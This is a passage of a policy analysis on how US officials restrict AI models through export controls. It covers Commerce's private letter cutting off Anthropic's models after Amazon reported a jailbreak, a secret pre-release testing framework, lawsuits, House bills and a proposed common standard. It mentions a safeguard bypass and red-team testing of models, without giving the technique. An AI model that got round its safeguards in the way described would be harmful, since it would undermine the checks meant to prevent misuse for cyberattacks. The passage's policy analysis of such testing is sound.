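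After the June letter, BIS took neither step. No other lab is known to have received a letter, and nearly six months later BIS had published no rule on access to AI models. The department can reasonably answer that the two cases differ. It wanted to keep advanced chips out of China for years, which called for a lasting rule, but it lifted the control on Anthropic within weeks and had no control left to extend to other labs. However, Lutnick kept the right to bring the control back, and Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict other labs' models too. Labs need to know the terms of this power just as much when officials are not using it. Kessler also said in July that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

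BIS's November 2026 regulation on remote access to chips is a rule of this kind. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), exporters add up the total processing performance, BIS's existing measure of computing power, of all the advanced chips that serve the restricted companies at a data centre and its linked sites. The limit is 12 million. The rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies.

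BIS also requires exporters to obtain information about who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS will review licence applications case by case. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence, and the public has 60 days to comment.

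A data-centre operator in Norway can therefore work out whether the rule applies to it, and so can its competitors, whereas on June 11 no lab could have done the same for its model. Publishing a rule also need not be slow. The November rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication and BIS can revise it after reading the comments.

The rule has defects. BIS announced that it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Lawyers also doubt that BIS can require licences for renting computing power, for much the same reasons they doubt its power over remote use of models. Katten found that the rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers, but that its introduction seems to require a licence for them after 90 days. Companies can now point out such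 contradictions, and the public will see how BIS resolves them.

The rule includes a new is-informed clause, so BIS can still write privately to one company about a risk the threshold misses. Such a letter would be easier to judge for consistency than Anthropic's, because anyone who saw it could compare it with the published rule.

### Two routes to a published rule for models

BIS could publish a control on models in at least two ways. The first is ECRA's emerging-technology process (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Lutnick relied on part of this section in June. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments jointly identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. The public must have a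 chance to comment. Commerce then imposes controls, which may include "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence.

The House members asked whether the department had followed this process before it treated Anthropic's models as an emerging technology. The department could answer that interim controls exist for urgent cases, and the members could reply that even those controls apply only to technologies the departments have already identified. The wording favours the members, but their reading would make interim controls of little use in a sudden emergency.

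If officials had followed the process, they would have had to consider Kimi K2.7 before restricting Fable 5. But the process can be very slow. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of possible emerging technology, including AI, but this did not lead to a general control on AI models.

The second route is a temporary category called 0Y521. BIS can place an item there, in consultation with the Defense and State departments, if the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if there are foreign policy reasons to control it. BIS publishes a description of the item, and the control normally lasts a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. BIS required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and invited comments. Its rule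 described what the software did and named no company.

Lutnick could have sent the letter on June 12, and BIS could have spent the next few weeks writing a 0Y521 entry to replace it. To write the entry, officials would have had to decide what worried them. If they had described what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, the entry would also have covered GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If they had described Mythos 5's ability to build complete attacks, they would have needed evidence that the bypass gave users that ability.

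| Instrument | How fast | Who can read the terms | Who else takes part | Are rivals covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private letter | Hours | The recipient, unless someone discloses it | Nobody has to | Only if they get letters too |
| Interim final rule | In force on publication | Everyone | Usually other departments; the public comments afterwards | Everyone who meets the description |
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | Probably weeks | Everyone | Defense and State | Everyone who meets the description |
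| Emerging-technology process | Months or years | Everyone | Several departments and the public | Everyone who meets the description |
| Act of Congress | Months or years | Everyone | Both chambers and the president | Everyone who meets the definition |

### The secret testing framework

The administration has used neither route for models. It has relied on the voluntary framework that the June executive order called for, and has not published the terms. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking tests, and the threshold for coverage is also classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast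 them to everyone".

People who attended briefings described parts of the framework to Axios. They said it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Officials from several offices review each covered model for up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. The framework excludes open models and will probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems.

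Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined, according to the same accounts. Officials might call one lab's model state-of-the-art because it leads on hacking and another's because it leads on a general index. Without a single responsible office, one set of reviewers could also easily forget what another had decided about a similar model. The classified threshold may be more precise, but officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

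Some companies know more about the rules than others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. Smaller labs worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved, and open-weight companies don't know whether they could submit a model. Even if these labs' models are too weak for the framework to cover, a lab that is about to cross the threshold needs to know where the threshold is, and the three labs that commented on the draft had a head start.

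Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the leading labs may like this arrangement because they can expect officials to listen to them, and because a loosely defined group of "trusted partners" might help them keep competitors out. The article also notes that the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with such partners. Not every large lab necessarily wants this, since OpenAI objected to making government-approved access permanent.

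### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participating companies and the criteria for access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. Protect Democracy argues that courts can't review decisions they can't identify, and that excluded companies can't find out why officials excluded them. It also warns that labs release new models so often that officials may apply the framework to several more before anyone outside can read it.

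The science office soon released 132 pages. They were almost entirely redacted, but they showed that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

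The government explained its refusal in a letter and an index dated October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document of July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its only record on the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI labs, dated from June 25 to September 17, that name the partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

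Those 28 records are the best evidence so far of how officials handled several labs at once. They support Bloomberg's report that the government approved the names of OpenAI's partners in June, rather than just receiving them from OpenAI. They also suggest that officials were still clearing partners two weeks after GPT-6 Astra launched, possibly for another lab's model. The government could itself check these lists for consistency by comparing which companies each lab requested and which ones officials refused.

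The government's reasons for withholding the records vary in strength. It says the partner lists come from confidential customer lists, which companies have good reason to protect. An attacker might also want to know who has the strongest hacking tools. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners. The government also claims that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and cites an exemption that covers only classified information. But officials called the framework unclassified in August. They may have classified it later, or parts of it may quote the classified threshold. A third exemption, for internal deliberations, is hard to apply to a finished text if officials went through it with companies. No court is known to have ruled on these claims.

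### Public criteria and secret test questions

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published answers can end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. A list of the attacks that worry the National Security Agency would also show other countries what the agency knows and where American networks are weak.

Companies can also design around a published threshold. The October 2022 chip rule covered chips that exceeded set limits on both computing power and data transfer speed. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the computing power of the A100 but transferred data more slowly, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. BIS closed this gap a year later. A lab could similarly tune a model to score just below a known limit.

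The chip case also shows the benefit of publishing the rule. Everyone could see that the A800 kept within the limits, and any rival could build a similar chip under the same terms. When BIS changed the rule, the change applied to every chipmaker. If the limits had been secret, a competitor could not have told whether Nvidia had found a gap or received a favour.

Officials could keep the test questions secret and publish everything else, as a licensing board does with a medical exam. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a screen based on computing power or ability, updated over time, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Officials could go further and publish which abilities they test, the score that leads to a restriction, the number of attempts and hours for each model, how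 they treat uncertain results and who makes the decision. None of this would give a lab the answers or reveal a particular weakness in an American network.

When examiners test a closed-weight model over the internet, every question reaches the lab's servers, where the lab could copy it. The framework's high-security environment could protect the questions as well as the model if the lab's staff can't read the test logs.

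Examiners could also prove later that they had used the same questions for everyone. Before each round, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the questions were out of date, perhaps after a year, they would publish the file so that anyone could check that it matched the code. Some files would have to stay classified for longer, and a cleared inspector could check those. The fingerprint would not prove that examiners had worked equally hard on each model, so they would also need to record their hours and access.

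At present outsiders can't check even basic facts about the reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually wants fewer rules, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

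### The White House Accord

On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

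This is the closest the administration has come to giving rivals the same terms on the same dates. It also includes Meta, which had stayed out of early government testing in June. The common standards might help with export decisions if auditors checked each lab's safeguards the same way, because officials could then compare the findings. But companies will hire auditors before the minimum standards are due, so the first audits may measure different things. The commitments are also voluntary, concern how companies manage risk internally, and do not limit what the Commerce Department can put in a letter.

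### The two bills in Congress

Congress could bind the department. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced in the House on July 23, would give officials an open procedure for emergency orders against AI models. Neither bill had received a recorded floor vote by early December.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue a final order only after finding in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of every order, so its members could compare the treatment of different labs without relying on the secretary to answer their letters. Nolan quotes Trahan, one of the sponsors,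 as arguing that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

The bill has two gaps that matter for consistency. The first is that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the department raise that threshold but not lower it. By Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 would fall outside the bill, including its emergency powers.

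The second gap is that federal officials could still restrict a model by private letter. The act would be their only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason in June was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and his successors could argue that this is a different kind of risk. One lab might then get a written finding, a hearing and an expiry date, while another got a private letter with none of them, depending on which reason officials chose. Congress could prevent this by requiring the act's procedure whenever officials cut off the general public from a model, whatever reason they give.

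The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the power to the secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The House bill would require any order to be proportionate to the incident behind it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The secretary would report each order to Congress, including the company's name and the reason. Non-public information that companies gave the department would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so Congress would be better placed than the public to check whether companies were treated equally.

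If Congress passed both bills as written, two departments could issue orders against the same model under different definitions. Members would also have to decide whether the provision declaring the FRONTIER Act the only route blocked orders under the other act.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. Its lead sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, also signed the June 18 letter to Lutnick. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a package combining several AI bills. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

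## Rivals' complaints, political pressure and review by courts

Officials could write a neutral trigger, give every model the same tests and still treat labs unequally, because someone has to report a problem and someone has to decide whether to act on it. In June the report came from Amazon, which had financial interests on both sides of the outcome. The decision came from an administration that Anthropic was suing in two courts. Judges can correct some kinds of unfairness, but Congress has exempted export controls from the kind of review in which judges normally compare one company's treatment with another's.

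### Amazon as the complainant

Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to Claude, so it stood to lose money when Fable 5 went offline. But it also builds AI models that compete with Claude. A company that reports a business partner when doing so could hurt its own business is more believable than a rival that stands to gain, but outsiders can't tell how Amazon weighed these interests. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

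Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* noted that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or at the White House's request. If officials asked Amazon to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's model and asked nobody to look at OpenAI's, they singled out one lab before they had any evidence. Amazon's chief executive was one of several tech leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. The others may have had their own findings, or they may have been repeating Amazon's, in which case their calls added no independent evidence.

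A rival's report can be good evidence that a weakness exists. If Amazon hands over its prompts and code, an examiner can run them and check the result, whatever Amazon's motives. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris, the outside expert who read the paper, denied that the researchers got the output they described, but both disagreed with officials about what it meant.

The same report is poor evidence that one lab's model is worse than another's. Every strong model has narrow weaknesses, so officials would have received a similar report even if Fable 5 were no weaker than other models. Rivals also choose which models to test, and according to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested only Anthropic's.

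Officials could require a company that reports a rival to disclose what it owns, sells and builds, and whether anyone in government asked for the test. It should also list every other model it tried, including its own, and the attempts that failed. Its commercial interests shouldn't disqualify it, because many of the people best able to find weaknesses in a model work for other labs and cloud companies. CAISI should then try the reported technique on every comparable model, including any the reporting company makes.

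The developer also needs a chance to answer, and the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had one. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model, according to Financial Express. Anthropic's source told Axios that when the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, a little over four hours before the letter, it gave no details of the threat. A written notice with the evidence attached would have settled when Anthropic learned of the problem and given it something specific to rebut. A lab could use a right of reply to stall, so the reply should not delay an emergency suspension, but officials should have to answer it before they extend the suspension.

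These rules may deter complaints from a small security firm that depends on a lab for early access and expects the lab to learn its name. Officials could withhold the complainant's identity from the lab and the public but keep the disclosures on file for an inspector to read later.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic for months before the June letter. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous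 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing business with it, and formal designations under two laws followed within days.

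Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, and that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. Lin's reasoning resembles the check of removing the company's name from the official reason. Without the claim about the technology, the government's remaining complaint was about Anthropic's behaviour, much of which was public speech.

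The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), because the law before it depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and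 upfront enforcement of restrictions".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of defence work.

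Anthropic's objection matters for consistency because every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. If that alone counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate any of them and would have to choose which. Its best justification is that Anthropic differed from its competitors. Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Congress may remove that justification. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a pending defence bill would forbid the Pentagon to designate a domestic company for declining contract terms.

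### Whether the dispute explains the June letter

Some people see the June letter as a continuation of the February dispute. Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", and officials willing to do that in February might have done it again in June. A person familiar with the June episode told Axios its ultimate effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House."

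There is a good case on the other side. Hegseth and Lutnick run different departments, and other companies raised the alarm in June. Reuters noted that the letter came as the earlier dispute showed signs of easing in parts of the government. Lin herself cited White House talks about working with Anthropic on Mythos, which would be odd if officials wanted to ruin the company. Lutnick lifted the control after 18 days, and officials are not known to have restricted any later Claude models.

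In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in the earlier dispute on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In his view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Officials could apply this argument to the events of June by claiming that Anthropic had again put its own judgment of a risk above theirs.

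Lin's findings concern the president and the Pentagon and don't establish what Lutnick was thinking. The public evidence better fits the weaker claim that months of hostility made officials quicker to disbelieve Anthropic when it called the jailbreak minor. Nobody can prove that either, but it would be enough to make officials apply a neutral standard unevenly, even if no one meant to punish the company. For example, a lab on good terms with the White House might have been given the weekend to explain itself.

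### Export controls as leverage

In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. Stan reports that Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent and described the events of June as proof that the government would act. By Michael's account, Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. The Information titled its article on the interview *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

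Michael cannot issue an export control, but he is a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, where he handles lab relations and incident reporting. He also negotiated with Amodei over the Pentagon contract and wrote the four-page memorandum that Lin found was the government's entire rationale for its designation. If someone reports another bypass of a Claude model, one of the officials handling it will have been a party to the earlier dispute. He could step aside from decisions about Anthropic, as judges do when they have a stake in a case.

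Threatening penalties is an ordinary part of regulation, and a lab that ignores a working attack on its model should expect a penalty. When the threat enforces a published duty, such as fixing a serious vulnerability within a stated time, every lab faces the same threat. But if officials use threats to enforce whatever they happen to ask for, the risk of refusing depends on who is asking and what they want at the time.

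The government's leverage also varies between developers. A lab that depends on foreign subscriptions will concede more to avoid a worldwide ban than one with many other products, even if their models are equally dangerous. Successful threats leave little record, because the lab gives way and no letter is sent, so a count of letters would include only the companies that refused.

Two tests would help show whether officials are controlling a risk or bargaining with a company: whether they would restrict an equally dangerous model from a cooperative lab, and whether they would lift restrictions on a lab that had removed the danger but kept criticising them. The record since June is mixed. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 even though it was already working with them. They also lifted restrictions on Anthropic's models after a repair, but only once the company had promised to work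 with the government on future releases, a promise unrelated to the flaw Amazon found.

### What courts can check

A company that an agency treats worse than its competitor can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Judges then read the agency's record and ask whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence. The Kansas utility got the energy commission's order overturned through this kind of review.

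ECRA closes that route by exempting functions carried out under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exemption exists because these decisions often involve secret intelligence and foreign policy, which judges are poorly placed to second-guess. But it also means the department does not have to show a court that it considered GPT-5.5 before it restricted Fable 5. A lab that sued would have to bring one of five narrower claims.

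To win a claim that the department exceeded its power, the lab must show that the department clearly went beyond what Congress allowed, not just that the lab has the better reading of the law. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit applied this test to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on its Entity List over alleged forced labour, and judged the company unlikely to succeed. A lab could cite BIS's own published opinions to argue that remote use is not an export. The department would reply that the text is at worst ambiguous. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that a general system for approving AI models would need new legislation, partly because courts expect Congress to speak clearly on questions of great economic and political importance. That argument would be stronger against a permanent licensing system than against an 18-day control on one company.

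**Due process.** The lab must show that officials took away a constitutionally protected interest, such as liberty or property, without the notice and hearing that circumstances allowed. Lin found that Anthropic had a protected liberty interest and that the Pentagon had shown no urgency to justify skipping notice and a hearing. Lutnick could have cited a bypass that was open at that moment as evidence of urgency. A lab might also have to prove that a hearing would have changed the decision, because the D.C. Circuit majority excused the Pentagon's procedural failings on the ground that earlier process would not have affected the outcome. At a hearing, Anthropic could have offered its tests of other models, which bore directly on whether Fable 5 added any risk.

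An **equal protection** claim is probably the weakest, though it sounds closest to a demand for consistency. A company that alleges it was singled out must identify others in the same position, show that officials intentionally treated it differently, and show that no rational reason could explain the difference. Courts accept almost any plausible reason, even one that officials did not give at the time. The claim that Mythos was the best at writing exploits would probably be enough. Mark and Scher also think equal protection is unlikely to be a serious obstacle to restrictions on releasing models.

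To establish retaliation, Lin required Anthropic to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. In the Pentagon case, officials had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" in writing and acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

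The June letter would be much harder to challenge as retaliation. It came a day after Amazon's report, and the published excerpts contain no insults. Lin distinguished a Ninth Circuit case about an executive order that had no retaliatory language and a legitimate basis in national security, and a court might well treat the letter like that order. Still, retaliation is the one claim in which rivals' treatment could be important evidence. If officials learned of an equally serious bypass of another lab's model and did nothing, they would struggle to prove that they would have restricted Anthropic anyway. A lab singled out because it was small, or because a competitor had better connections, would have no speech on which to base a retaliation claim.

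**Restraint of speech.** A lab could argue that a licence requirement stops it from publishing something the First Amendment protects. The closest precedent is an export control case from the 1990s, in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish encryption software. Courts in California agreed that source code could be speech. Mark and Scher point out that the ruling is not binding and that the Ninth Circuit did not extend it to object code. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even where it applies, they expect courts to allow a licensing system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court has required such systems to reach decisions quickly and give applicants prompt access to a judge, which Lutnick's letter did not do. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into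 any licensing of weights, whether or not the weights are speech.

Any of these suits would also have to be fast, because the June control lasted only 18 days. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days, from March 11 to April 8, to deny Anthropic's emergency motion against the Pentagon's designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed the Pentagon's needs during a military conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

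### The case that ended without a ruling

The only known lawsuit against the June letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the letter cut them off even though their employer is American. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek an order blocking it in the meantime.

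Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter. It needed Lutnick's agreement to get its models back, and a lawsuit could have delayed that. The lab with the best evidence will often be in this position. A customer is freer to sue but has fewer arguments, since it can't easily claim that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech or treated Anthropic worse than OpenAI.

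Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether the letter was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the June 30 letter comes from an interested party. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always finishes too soon to litigate. Legion could have tried that argument, because Lutnick had kept the power to reinstate the control, but it would have had to pay for a long case with nothing immediate to win.

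### Who could review a control instead

A lab that suspects unequal treatment can rarely prove it, because the evidence is in its rivals' confidential test results and in private letters from BIS. A reviewer with a security clearance could see both. Under existing law, Congress could ask its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, to compare how officials had handled each lab, or the Commerce Department's inspector general could make the comparison. Either office could expose a pattern of favouritism but couldn't lift a control, and their reports often take months.

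Congress could go further and allow judges to review any export control that cuts off public access to a model. The law behind the Pentagon's surviving designation already sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, but Anthropic waited more than six months for an answer there. A new law would need a deadline of a week or two. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges rule on secret surveillance requests, shows that judges can work quickly with classified evidence. That court usually hears only from the government, so a version for AI models would have to let the lab's lawyers take part if they had security clearances.

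The reviewers could ask whether the official reason, with the company's name removed, also described a model that officials had not restricted. They would not need to decide how dangerous a model was, which officials are better able to judge. The control could stay in force during the review, so it would not delay officials in an emergency. Thayer criticised Lin's decision but agreed with her that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. Rival labs would have more reason to object to this kind of review, since a competitor's complaint could put their test results before a judge. The judge could read those results in private and tell the complaining lab only whether the comparison had gone in its favour.

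## A single standard written out and tested on real and invented cases

Companies, think tanks and members of Congress have each proposed parts of a common standard for restricting AI models. The nine clauses below combine these parts into one illustrative standard. No organisation has endorsed the combination, and officials could choose other margins and deadlines.

1. Covered item. The standard covers any general-purpose model, from a developer of any size, in two forms: its weights and remote access to it. A modified copy, or a product that gives a model new tools, counts as a new model.
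2. Trigger. Officials may restrict a model only if it completes an attack on a published list, such as taking over a defended company network, at a success rate at least 20 percentage points above that of the comparison tool in clause 4. Examiners test remote access with the safeguards on, using the best jailbreak they can find. They test weights with the safeguards off.
3. Testing. Developers submit models trained with more than 10^25 operations 30 days before release, and smaller ones if there is evidence of danger. A body that does not issue licences gives each model the same tasks, attempts and hours. If a developer refuses, officials may treat a model whose public version scores close to the trigger as having met it.
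4. Comparison. The comparison tool is the best one that American officials cannot withdraw, usually a model that anyone can download. A developer's own open models do not count in its favour.
5. Notice and reply. Officials send the developer their evidence in writing and allow 72 hours for an answer. In an emergency they may suspend the model first.
6. Graduated measures. Officials choose the mildest measure that removes the added risk: a repair, a block on one function, a limit to vetted customers, or suspension. Customers qualify under one set of published criteria, whichever lab's model they want.
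7. Written reasons. Officials publish their reason without the company's name, list the other models it describes and state what would end the restriction. They give details that would help an attacker only to Congress and the reviewing judge.
8. Expiry. An emergency suspension lapses after 72 hours unless tests show that the model meets the trigger. Other restrictions lapse after 45 days unless fresh tests justify renewal. If officials miss a deadline, the developer may go ahead. An unclear result ends a suspension of remote access, but it delays a release of weights by up to 30 days.
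9. Review. A judge with a security clearance decides within 14 days whether the published reason also describes a model that officials left alone. This applies whatever law officials used.

BIS could adopt most of these clauses by regulation. Clause 9 would need an act of Congress, and control over remote use probably would too. To control weights before publication, BIS would have to amend its exclusion for published software.

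### Where the proposals disagree

The proposals differ most over which developers to cover. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act has a higher computing threshold but no minimum revenue in its lowest tier. Clause 1 ignores revenue too, because revenue tests usually look at past sales. The AI Kill Switch Act uses the previous year's figure, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that this would leave a new product uncovered on its first and most dangerous day.

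Dean Ball, who wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that nobody knew the requirements, would rather regulate labs than individual models. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Once And Future Fable #5* as expecting the First Amendment to place real limits on state intervention. Regular audits of each lab would fit Ball's approach, but they would not settle how officials should respond when someone reports a bypass on a Friday afternoon. Clauses 2 and 7 address his complaint by requiring officials to publish the list of attacks and the conditions for lifting a restriction.

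The comparison in clause 4 comes from Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, which gives a low score to abilities that people can already get elsewhere. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, help with a cyber weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The best argument against waiting for such a comparison is Hoefer's point that nobody can "un-export a capability" once it has spread. Clause 8 applies this argument to weights, where a mistake is permanent. An unclear result matters less for remote access, which a developer can switch off at any time.

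Clause 3, on testing, follows the Federation of American Scientists, which wants federally funded research centres to assess models while agencies with security clearances keep the final decision. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. The research centres already do defence work, which partly answers his objection, and they would have no earlier decisions to defend.

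Clause 6 combines Rasser's scale of remedies with another idea from the Federation of American Scientists, which is that NIST, the federal standards agency, should publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* noted that in June nobody could apply to join the list of organisations allowed to use GPT-5.6.

The bills also differ on what happens when officials miss a deadline. Gottheimer's bill allows 30 days for a review, with a possible 30-day extension, and a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish in time. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's request for reconsideration fails if the secretary does not answer. Clause 8 follows Gottheimer's bill because officials control how many examiners they assign and could otherwise keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

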